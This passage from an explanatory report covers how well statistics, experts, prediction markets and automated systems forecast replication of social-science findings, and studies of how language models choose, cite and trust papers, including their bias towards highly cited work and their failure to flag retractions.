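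Another signal is how plausible the claim was before the study was run. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 prominent findings, and 59% of their predictions were right. When the researchers told them how strong the original evidence was, their accuracy rose to 67%. In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, surveys of experts were right 66% of the time. The two groups judged different sets of studies, so the comparison is loose, but readers who use common sense and consider the strength of the evidence seem to predict replication nearly as well as experts.

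### Turning a p-value into a probability

Vu and Faridani convert p-values into replication chances with a measure they call predictive power. It is the probability that a published finding with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same sample size:

Predictive power = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)] φ(c − z) π(z) dz ÷ ∫ φ(c − z) π(z) dz

- z is a true effect divided by the study's standard error. A study with 80% power has a z of 2.8.
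- π(z) is how common each true effect is in the field, treating positive and negative effects alike.
- c is the test statistic that goes with the p-value, such as 1.96 for p = 0.05.
- φ(c − z) is the height of the bell curve, which measures how readily a true effect of z produces that statistic.
- 1 − Φ(1.96 − z) is an area under the same curve and gives the chance that the repeat succeeds.

The formula is a weighted average of the replication chances for different possible effects. An effect gets more weight if it is common in the field and would often produce the observed p-value.

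A finding is more likely to replicate if its p-value is well below 0.05 and the idea was plausible before the study. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 20 are true and 80 are false, and each study of a true idea has 80% power. A true idea is about 2.4 times as likely as a false one to give a p-value very close to 0.05. The odds that such a finding is true are therefore 20 × 2.4 to 80, or about 37%. True findings replicate 80% of the time and false ones 2.5% of the time, so the chance of replication is about 32%. A p-value very close to 0.005 is about 26 times as likely from a true idea, which raises the chance of replication to 70%. If half of the ideas were true instead of a fifth, the chance at p = 0.05 would be 57%.

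Publication bias doesn't change these figures if publication depends on the p-value alone. If journals reject nine in ten papers with a p-value near 0.05, they reject true and false findings in the same proportion, and the remaining papers still have a 32% chance of replicating. But if editors accept weaker evidence for surprising results, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect, the published papers with weak p-values will include more unlikely claims. Selective analysis can also distort the estimate. Nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 has little effect, because the chance of replication is nearly the same at both values, but a researcher who tries 20 analyses and reports the one with p = 0.005 could make the estimate much too high.

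To apply the formula, Vu and Faridani estimated how common different true effects are from the original studies in three of the replication projects, correcting for publication bias. They got these chances of replication at the original sample size:

| Original p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
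| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| p-value needed for an 80% chance | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The 0.05 threshold has no special importance here, since moving from a p-value of 0.10 to 0.05 raises the chance of replication by only 3 to 6 percentage points. On the psychology curve, the walking study's p-value of 0.03 gives it a little over a one-in-four chance of replicating. Actual replication projects mostly used larger samples than the originals, which Vu and Faridani estimate raised success rates by about a third. The economics curve is based on only 18 studies and the *Nature* and *Science* curve on only 21, so small differences between columns mean little.

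An assistant should look for the exact p-value or recalculate it from the other numbers in the paper. In one example from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a paper reported only "p < .05" for a result whose exact p-value was 0.006. On the psychology curve, that difference raises the chance of replication from 22% to a little over 40%.

Vu and Faridani also applied a more flexible version of the method to a large collection of economics papers. At p = 0.05, randomised trials had a 34% chance of replicating, compared with 43% to 50% for studies that draw causal conclusions from observational data. Vu and Faridani attribute most of the difference to sample size. A repeat of an observational study can share the original's bias, so the higher replication rate doesn't make these studies more trustworthy.

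### Grading forecasts with the Brier score

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim replicates and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for every claim scores exactly 0.25, so a method has to score below 0.25 to be worth using.

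Say a forecaster rates ten claims. She gives five of them a 0.9 chance, and four replicate. She gives the other five a 0.3 chance, and one replicates. Her Brier score is 0.17, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

**Uncertainty** measures how hard the task is. It equals the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and is highest when half of the claims replicate.

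**Resolution** measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. The claims in her two groups replicated at rates of 80% and 20%, each 30 points from the 50% base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

**Calibration error** is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates. She said 90% where the rate was 80%, and 30% where it was 20%. Both gaps are 0.1, so the error is 0.1² = 0.01.

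Her score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17. If she had sorted the claims equally well but said 100% and 0%, her calibration error would have been 0.04 and her score 0.20. Forecasters with little resolution can easily do worse than 0.25 by giving extreme probabilities.

Resolution is closely tied to correlation. If forecasts and outcomes correlate at r and half of the claims replicate, well-calibrated forecasts will score roughly 0.25 × (1 − r²). In the example r is 0.6, so she would have scored 0.16 if her forecasts had been perfectly calibrated.

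Vu and Faridani compared predictive power with prediction markets on 70 studies that had both kinds of forecast, recalculating predictive power for the sample sizes the replicators actually used. Predictive power scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, where lower is better. With only 70 studies, that gap is far too small to show that predictive power is the better forecast. The results also varied by project, with predictive power doing better in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and the markets doing better on the *Nature* and *Science* papers (0.190 against 0.217).

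In psychology, the formula and the experts both scored 0.243, barely better than always forecasting 50%. A constant forecast of 36%, the psychology project's overall replication rate, would have done better, scoring about 0.23, if these studies replicated at the same rate. Still, it is impressive that the formula did about as well as experts who could read the papers, since it used only test statistics and had not learned from any replication results. An assistant could run the calculation instantly.

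### Betting and structured discussion

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. Suppose a contract pays $1 and costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the study has a 75% chance of replicating expects to gain 15 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 60% sell, which pushes it down. The final price serves as the group's forecast.

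Chandrashekar and colleagues ran prediction markets on 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making, from papers with a median of 1,039 citations. Each participant received $50 to trade with over two weeks and could read the original article and the replication plan. Of the 28 findings, 16 (57%) replicated, which is about the same rate as for ordinary findings.

The markets predicted a replication rate of 70%, which was too optimistic. Prices were on the correct side of 50% for 18 of the 28 findings (64%), and their correlation with the outcomes was 0.43, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.69. Their Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.245 from applying the actual overall replication rate to every study. A survey of the same participants before trading also got 18 right, but its correlation was only 0.26. The analyses were not registered in advance, and with so few studies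 the results were unstable, with a correlation of 0.08 in the first round of markets and 0.56 in the second.

Earlier markets did somewhat better. In Gordon and colleagues' pooled data, prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes and were right 73% of the time, but they overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points. An assistant that finds a market price for a claim should therefore estimate a somewhat lower chance of replication than the price implies.

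Structured groups make forecasts without betting. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has four steps:

1. Each person studies the claim and makes a first estimate.
2. The group compares estimates and discusses the reasons for them.
3. Each person makes a second estimate, which may differ from the first.
4. A formula combines the second estimates into one number.

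*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes a pilot in which five groups of five people judged 25 claims this way. The repliCATS project then used the protocol for 4,000 claims as part of SCORE, and the data paper *repliCATS-SCORE* lists 38 ways of combining the answers. Participants may not need long experience. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), groups judged 100 claims from early pandemic research, and beginners were not significantly less accurate than more experienced participants.

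SCORE compared both methods. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, 37 of which had a strong independent replication to check the forecast against.

| Method | Typical accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured groups (repliCATS) | 68% | 78% |
| Prediction markets and surveys (Replication Markets) | 73% | 76% |

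The Center for Open Science's press release swaps the two best figures, so an assistant that relies on it will attribute each method's result to the other.

The best figures overstate accuracy, because the researchers could identify the best version of each method only after seeing the outcomes. With 37 replications, 78% means 29 correct and 76% means 28, so the two methods differ by one study. The markets' typical accuracy of 73% has a margin of error from about 57% to 85%. Another measure, the AUC, is the chance that a claim that replicated received a higher forecast than one that didn't, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both methods had a typical AUC of 0.76. People can clearly tell strong claims from weak ones to some extent, but the data don't show which method of asking them works better.

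### SCORE's machine forecasts

Three teams built automated forecasting systems for SCORE. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, a prediction market in which software agents trade. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+. The techniques included models of a paper's measurable features, networks of linked facts, and analysis of how a paper argues for its conclusion.

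*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three systems failed at the main task, separating replicable claims from non-replicable ones, though they could match the spread of human judgements moderately well.

The training target probably contributed to the failure. The teams had few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict human experts' forecasts. Suppose a system's scores correlate at 0.5 with those forecasts, and the forecasts correlate at 0.45 with replication. Unless the system detects something the experts missed, its scores will correlate with replication at only about 0.2, and a few dozen replications can't reliably distinguish that from zero.

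The failure was disappointing because earlier models had done well. Altmejd and colleagues reported about 70% accuracy, similar to the text-based psychology model discussed earlier. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues examined 299 replications and found that a paper's wording predicted the outcome even after accounting for its design, results and authors. But most of those replications came from a few projects, heavily weighted towards psychology. A model can learn patterns that hold in such a collection but not in education or finance.

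Combining human judgment with software might help predict whether a finding will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained software trading agents on 402 replications, 252 of them in psychology, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. They then let researchers trade against the agents on 30 SCORE claims. According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, 97 researchers took part. The mixed markets matched or beat software-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had five claims, so one lucky guess could change the ranking.

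### From a correlation to a probability

SCORE also measured how strongly many possible signs of credibility correlate with replication. A short calculation turns a correlation, such as 0.23, into a probability, which is easier to interpret.

If half of all claims replicate and the signal follows a bell curve, a correlation of r between the signal and replication means that each standard deviation of the signal changes the chance of replication by about 50 × r percentage points. Claims above the median on the signal average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so their chance is 50% plus 40 × r points. Claims in the top fifth average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their chance is 50% plus 70 × r points.

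| Correlation with replication | Chance if above the median | Chance if in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.23 | 59% | 66% |
| 0.47 | 69% | 83% |

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that human and machine forecasts of replication, taken together, had a median correlation of 0.23 with the outcomes, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47. The human forecasts are probably near the top of that range, because their AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

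The 0.08 is the median size of the correlations for other possible indicators of credibility. The Center for Open Science gives disciplinary norms and journal policies as examples of these indicators, so an assistant shouldn't quote the figure as a result for citation counts or impact factors. The direct tests of those two signals, described earlier, found links close to zero. The 0.08 also combines three outcomes, because Abatayo and colleagues compared the indicators with reproducibility and robustness as well as replicability.

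Even 53% is probably too high for a typical indicator. The median correlation of 0.08 ignores whether each correlation was positive or negative, and with 100 to 164 papers, chance alone would give useless indicators a median of about 0.05 to 0.07. A few indicators may be much better than the median, as the largest correlation was 0.55. That correlation may involve data or code sharing, which went with much higher reproducibility in SCORE. If so, it would be weak evidence about replication, because the correlations among replicability, reproducibility and robustness were only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23.

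Many weak signals can together improve an assistant's prediction if they are independent. If a claim were above the median on five independent signals, each with a correlation of 0.08 with replication, its chance of replicating would rise from 50% to about 65%. But real signals overlap. Journals with strict policies may also publish larger studies with smaller p-values, and a forecaster who read the paper has already taken its p-value into account. An assistant that starts from a prediction market's price and then adjusts it for the p-value would count the same evidence twice.

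### Three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science launched a public competition in 2025 to see whether other teams could predict replication better than SCORE's algorithms. The teams received hundreds of past replication results for training. For each new claim, they got details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models, to score each claim from 0 to 1.

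| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the round 1 results, published in November 2025, every team's forecasts scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Claims replicated about half the time regardless of how confident the teams were, so the forecasts barely distinguished claims that replicated from claims that didn't, and the confident scores only added calibration error.

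In round 2, higher scores now went with higher replication rates across the whole range, according to the Center for Open Science. A preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The teams could now train on the round 1 outcomes, which the organisers had released. Those outcomes and the round 2 claims both came from SCORE, so some of the improvement may reflect what the teams learned about SCORE in particular.

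Round 3 tested this by drawing its claims from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. The Center for Open Science published the results in August 2026. The forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones, but the gap between the top and bottom fifths fell from 45 percentage points in round 2 to 32. A signal with a correlation of about 0.23 would produce a gap of that size. The claims teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted, which suggests that calibration was the bigger problem.

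The Center suspects that teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a correlation of 0.23 would score about 0.237. Overestimating every claim's chance of replicating by 9 percentage points, the difference between the replication rates in rounds 2 and 3, would add 0.008 to that score and remove more than half of its advantage over 0.25. An assistant that applied a forecasting model to a new field would face the same problem, even if the model still ranked the claims sensibly.

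These results need some caution because the table counts only each team's best set of forecasts, which the organisers could identify only after they knew the outcomes. In round 3, the top fifth also contained only about eight claims per team, and different teams often rated the same ones highly. The Center promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's systems, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

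The Center's stated goal is a Brier score consistently below 0.20. Reaching it with good calibration requires a correlation of about 0.45, close to what SCORE's human forecasters achieved. Brian Nosek, the Center's director, told Zimmer in April that the machines were picking up some signal but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use them alone.

No forecaster can reach a perfect score of zero, because replication outcomes are partly luck. If a true effect is half the reported size and the replication has 64% power to detect it, the best possible forecast is 0.64, which scores 0.23 on average. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, used simulations based on SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a finding replicated. Some forecasts that look wrong may therefore be right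 about the effect, because a single replication is a noisy test of it.

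## Which papers do language models choose to cite and believe?

Language models tend to choose papers with far more citations than the ones human authors choose for the same purpose. In a 2025 medical test, they also failed to discount weak studies the way expert reviewers do. Choosing a paper and deciding how much to rely on it are separate behaviours. An assistant could pick a famous study and still warn that it had only 80 participants, or find an obscure one and repeat its conclusion as fact.

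A model that favours highly cited papers can miss the best evidence on an old claim, which is often a later replication that usually has few citations. In the walking example, the 2008 paper might have 900 citations and the 2022 replication 30, so the model will pick the inflated estimate. The preference doesn't by itself fill answers with false findings, because citation counts barely predict whether a claim will replicate.

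### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, tested which papers a model suggests without searching. They took 166 machine learning papers from four leading conferences, all posted online after GPT-4's training cutoff. They gave GPT-4 each paper's authors, abstract and introduction, with the citations anonymized, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation. About 64% of the suggested papers existed. The median citation count of these real suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the papers actually cited, and the gap remained after adjusting for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

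In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, a larger study covering many fields, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers. About 90% of the suggestions that matched a real publication were in the top 10% most cited for their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate among the papers' original references.

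GPT-4o also favoured prestigious journals. Its ten most frequent journals included *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation*, none of which were in the authors' ten, but not *PLOS ONE*, which was. The evidence from the machine learning conferences is more mixed. When GPT-4 suggested a different venue from the authors' choice, it leaned towards the prestigious NeurIPS conference, but also towards preprints and minor outlets.

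Only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggestions matched a real publication, which could exaggerate its preference for highly cited papers. A model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so the unmatched suggestions may include garbled attempts at obscure ones. To check for this, the researchers compared the matched suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references from each paper's own list. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations. Their median publication year was the same as that of the authors' references.

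Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten models on questions about structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI. Among the references Naser could confirm, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the median citation counts for these fields at 50 to 100.

That comparison overstates the bias for two reasons. The prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, which favors famous papers. A field's median paper is also the wrong baseline, because human authors often cite famous papers too. If a field has 90 papers with 10 citations each and 10 papers with 1,000 each, the median paper has 10 citations, but 92% of all citations go to the papers with 1,000. A fairer baseline is what a human author cited in the same place.

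### What a citation is for

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison sentence by sentence in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025 and removed nearly 64,000 citation sentences, one at a time. They gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the citing paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite. Each model had to suggest that number of real papers and write the missing sentence.

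Another model then labelled the purpose of every sentence, both human-written and model-written. A supporting citation backs the author's claim or approach, a contrasting citation disputes the cited work or presents it as a competitor, and a mentioning citation gives background.

When citing for the same purpose, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers human authors chose. The ratio was about 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was highest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did (ratios of 0.88 and 0.78).

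The age gap between the models' references and human ones, however, was widest for contrasting citations. Human authors used their newest references to dispute or compete with earlier work. These averaged 2.25 years old, compared with 2.93 years for supporting citations. The models' contrasting references were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones. The abstract describes the preferences for popular papers and for older ones as both stronger in contrasting citations, so an assistant that reads only the abstract will report the popularity result backwards.

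The age gap exists partly because the models' training data ended before the newest papers appeared. When Liu and colleagues counted only works from before 2024, the gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others.

The models also wrote fewer critical sentences. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the human total but 11% to 17% of the models'. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's version stayed contrasting 35% to 51% of the time and became supporting 13% to 31% of the time. Supporting sentences became contrasting in only 4% to 8% of cases.

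In one example, the human author cited evidence that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper suggesting that theory of mind may have emerged in language models, and wrote a sentence endorsing that finding. A reader of GPT-5.1's version would not learn that the finding is disputed.

Three human annotators found the same shift in a small sample, so it isn't just an artifact of the model that did the labelling. GPT-5.1 wrote about as few contrasting citations even when given the whole paragraph and the abstract. Live web search didn't help either. In a sample where a third of the human citations were contrasting, 10.9% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting without search and 10.2% with it. The search test measured only the purpose of the citations, so it can't show whether searching reduces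 the preference for popular papers.

Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, compared with less than 2% for every model. But the models' other citation habits make them likely to leave out failed replications, which are usually recent, little cited and critical of earlier work.

### Same abstract, different prestige

Highly cited papers may also have clearer abstracts or suit the question better. To separate fame from content, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues kept each paper's title and abstract fixed and changed only details such as the venue, the citation count, and the authors' institutions and h-indices (*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, 2026). An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate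 papers, and asked for the single best paper.

The researchers had the models answer each question with the papers' true details, then with the details of prestigious and obscure papers swapped, and then with the details of middle-ranked papers inflated. The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations overall. The rate was 22.4% for GPT-5.4, 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but 63.2% for a small version of Llama 3.1. Inflating the details of middle-ranked papers changed 21.7% of the recommendations overall.

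These rates probably include some noise, because they compare single runs at the models' default settings, where a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The share of recommendations that went to each group of papers is better evidence, because random changes should largely cancel out over thousands of answers.

| True standing of the paper | Share of candidates | Chosen with true details | Chosen after the swap | Chosen after inflation |
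|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52% | 33% | 49% |
| Middle | 30% | 21% | 29% | 23% |
| Low | 20% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Recent | 20% | 15% | 18% | 16% |

Top papers received over half of the recommendations when shown with their true details, but only about a third after the swap, barely more than their share of the candidates. Prestige affected the models' choices, but it was not the only factor. If the models had followed prestige alone, the low-ranked papers would have become the new favourites after the swap, but they were recommended only in proportion to their share of the candidates.

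Adding prestige had much less effect. Middle-ranked papers gained only two percentage points from inflated details, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose these papers slightly less often than chance. A false claim of prestige may therefore do little to promote a paper, at least with the stronger models.

Venue mattered most in a pilot test on three small models. Citation count had less than half as much influence, and the authors' institution had almost none. That order may not hold for larger models or for medicine, where journals have a different role from computer science conferences.

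Telling the models to ignore prestige only partly helped. A forceful instruction to judge the abstract alone reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder one had little effect overall and seems to have made the three strongest models slightly worse. Under the forceful instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell more sharply, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so an explanation that leaves out the journal's name is poor evidence that the name had no influence. A developer who wants to remove the influence of prestige would do better to hide signs of it from the model than to tell the model to ignore them.

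### Choices when prestige is hidden

Language models cite papers unevenly even when signs of prestige are hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which means training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors with invented ones, assigned years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts. For each of 120 writing tasks, a model was given 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten.

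All eleven models repeatedly cited the same papers. The twelve most cited papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The models' preferences were similar even across companies, with an average correlation of 0.65. They tended to favour papers on core methods over applied work, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their combined choices showed no clear favourites. The comparison is limited because one person did 41 of the 53. Consistency can be reasonable, since a careful reader who thinks ten papers are the most relevant should choose them every time. But because the models agree with each other, asking three of them provides less evidence than asking three independent experts.

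Naser could match only 16.5% of the references suggested by just one model to a real publication, compared with 95.6% of those suggested by three or more. Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, but it doesn't show that the paper's findings are reliable, because the models may share a tendency to cite it.

In tests on GPT-5 mini, Alemohammad and colleagues found that the randomly assigned publication year on its own explained less than 2% of the variation in how often the model cited each paper. The years ran only from 2017 to 2022, so a paper from 1985 might fare differently. The invented surnames had a larger effect, although they were meaningless. Names also affected the choice in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025), where GPT-4o favoured papers with male author names when one gender outnumbered the other in the list, but not when the numbers were equal.

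### Do models discount weak studies?

After choosing a paper, a language model still has to judge how much to believe it. Systematic reviews offer a way to test that judgment, because experts assess the quality of each study before drawing a conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and Sun, 2025) gave language models the studies behind findings from 100 such reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the experts'.

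All of the models lacked the experts' scepticism towards low-quality findings and gave overconfident answers. The models tended to do worse as the amount of text grew. Larger models were not consistently better, step-by-step reasoning did not necessarily help, and extra training on medical knowledge made the results worse.

These findings come from May 2025, and the models now in use are much stronger, so the size of the problem may have changed. The design also can't show which weaknesses the models overlooked. A model might miss a small sample, fail to notice that patients knew which treatment they were getting, or notice both and give them too little weight. The experts' conclusions aren't a perfect standard either, since reviews can include unreliable trials.

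Jinadu and colleagues mention a related study by Howell and colleagues, which found that language models favored prestige over merit when reviewing papers. This is closer to a test of belief than the recommendation experiments, because a reviewer judges whether the work is good, while a model that recommends a paper may only be judging that it fits the question.

A sharper test would change only a study's quality. A developer could show a model two versions of the walking study that both report an advantage of 1.5 words, one with 80 students and the other with 2,000. The model should be far more confident in the larger one. The developer could then keep the sample fixed and change the journal from an obscure title to *Nature*, which should hardly affect the model's confidence. If the journal changes the model's confidence more than the sample size does, the model is using the wrong signal.

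### Why models favour the same papers

**Repetition in training text** is the most obvious explanation. A paper with 5,000 citations appears in 5,000 reference lists, often beside a sentence about what it found, so its title and claims recur in the text a model is trained on. Two studies fit this explanation. In the conference study by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4 was most likely to name the paper that the authors had cited when that paper was famous, and most likely to invent a reference when it was obscure. All ten of Naser's models also invented more references when the prompt asked for recent work than for foundational work.

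If repetition is the cause, larger models might do better because they can memorize more obscure papers. *Galactica* (2022), which describes an early language model for science, reported that larger versions of the model distributed their citations in a way closer to that of human authors. But Naser found that the two models that invented the fewest references also chose the most highly cited papers.

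Alemohammad and colleagues tested part of this explanation by having models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts. Four of the rewrites replaced nearly all of the original phrasing but kept the meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between the old and new versions, so it was not relying on exact wording remembered from training. It may still have recognised the papers by their content, or learned what kind of idea usually gets cited. Models also preferred some papers over others among those they had written earlier in the experiment. These papers could not have been in any training data, so memory of particular papers can't be the whole cause. To test repetition directly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text that mentions the same paper more or less often.

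**Search ranking** may add to the preference, because an assistant that searches can choose only from the results it gets. Jinadu and colleagues write that Perplexity, Elicit and Semantic Scholar's AI features rank papers by title, abstract and metadata, not full text. Metadata can include the citation count, journal and date, but how much weight each tool gives them is unclear from this description. Von Hippel noted that Google Scholar tends to place highly cited original studies above their replications.

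Modest preferences can compound. If a search engine is three times as likely to return a famous paper as an obscure one, and the model is then twice as likely to pick it, the famous paper is six times as likely to appear in the answer. Alemohammad and colleagues removed the effect of ranking by drawing the candidates at random, and the models still concentrated their citations. Ranking is not the only cause, then, but their experiment can't show how much it adds in a real tool. A user can get a rough idea by asking a tool about a claim that failed a replication and checking whether the answer mentions the replication.

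**User preference** could favour famous papers in two ways. People who ask for the key papers on a topic are asking for famous ones, so an assistant that supplies them is answering the request. Companies also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer references they recognise. These studies didn't vary the ratings, so they can't show whether this happens. Jinadu and colleagues suspect that the extra training given to the strongest models makes them less sensitive to prestige, but they didn't test that either.

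### The citation loop

If researchers accept a model's suggestions, its preference for highly cited papers could reinforce itself. The model suggests such a paper, researchers cite it, and its citation count goes up. Search engines that use the count then rank the paper higher, and it appears more often in later models' training data.

The citation loop increases the ratio between two papers' citation counts only if authors favor the more cited paper by more than its existing lead. Suppose two equally sound papers address the same question, one with 100 citations and the other with 50, and 60 new papers each cite one of them. If authors choose in proportion to the existing counts, the first paper gains 40 citations and the second gains 20, so the ratio stays at two to one. If assistants make authors four times as likely to choose the first paper, it gains 48 and the second gains 12. The ratio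 then rises to about 2.4 to one (148 to 62) without any new evidence about either paper.

Citation counts would also become less informative. A thousand citations are supposed to reflect the decisions of many authors. If most of those authors took suggestions from a few models that tend to suggest similar papers, the count would reflect far fewer independent judgements. Using models from several companies would only partly solve this. In Alemohammad and colleagues' data, even the best mixture of models kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration.

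Researchers have measured parts of this loop. The studies of citation choice show the preference, and model-written references are probably reaching papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist. This suggests that some authors paste in a model's suggestions without checking them. Real papers suggested by models presumably get into reference lists the same way but are much harder to spot.

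The remaining question is whether the extra citations make a paper more likely to be recommended later. Alemohammad and colleagues came close to testing this by running their experiment for twelve rounds and adding the models' own papers to the pool each time. But they drew the candidates at random, so a citation never improved a paper's chance of being seen, and they say this was not a feedback loop. As the original papers became rarer in the pool, the models cited them more often when they appeared, and the average rate rose from 33% to about 63%. The models' preference persisted, but the experiment can't show whether citations would have strengthened it.

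To measure the whole loop, researchers would need to follow papers for several years and compare fields where authors rely heavily on AI assistants with fields where they don't. If the loop exists, citations in the AI-reliant fields should become more concentrated on a few papers, and the papers that gain the most citations should be those that models had already recommended.

If language models strongly favored papers that are already highly cited, the main harm would be that replications, which start with few citations, would become even harder to find. Citation counts would lose little information about reliability, because they were already a poor guide to it before language models existed.

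## Do AI research tools notice retracted papers?

AI research tools often don't notice retracted papers. In tests from 2024 and 2025, language models working from memory missed most retractions, and search tools regularly cited retracted papers without a warning. At least one tool improved quickly with better retraction data.

Retraction is a useful test because a journal either has or hasn't retracted a paper, whereas careful readers can disagree about how far to trust an untested claim from a study of 80 students. Retractions are also usually easy to find, despite exceptions like the omega-3 trial. A journal retracted a breast cancer paper in May 2025, and MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that the publisher and PubMed both marked it clearly. An assistant that presents such a paper as sound either hasn't checked for a retraction or hasn't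 reported the one it found.

### Models answering from memory

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues ran the first large test in September 2024 and reported it in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025). They chose 217 papers that had drawn heavy attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the research on a British scale from one star to four.

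None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The average rating was at least 2.5 stars for 190 of the papers, and 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

For two further papers, the researchers mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and GPT-4o-mini gave those papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. It marked papers down heavily when the notice was in the prompt.

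Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers withdrawn only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model called the claim true or probably true in 44% of answers, consistent with research in 10%, and partly true in 13%. It called the claim false in only 1%. The model endorsed 12 claims every time. For another five, it called the claim true in some answers and unproven or untrue in others.

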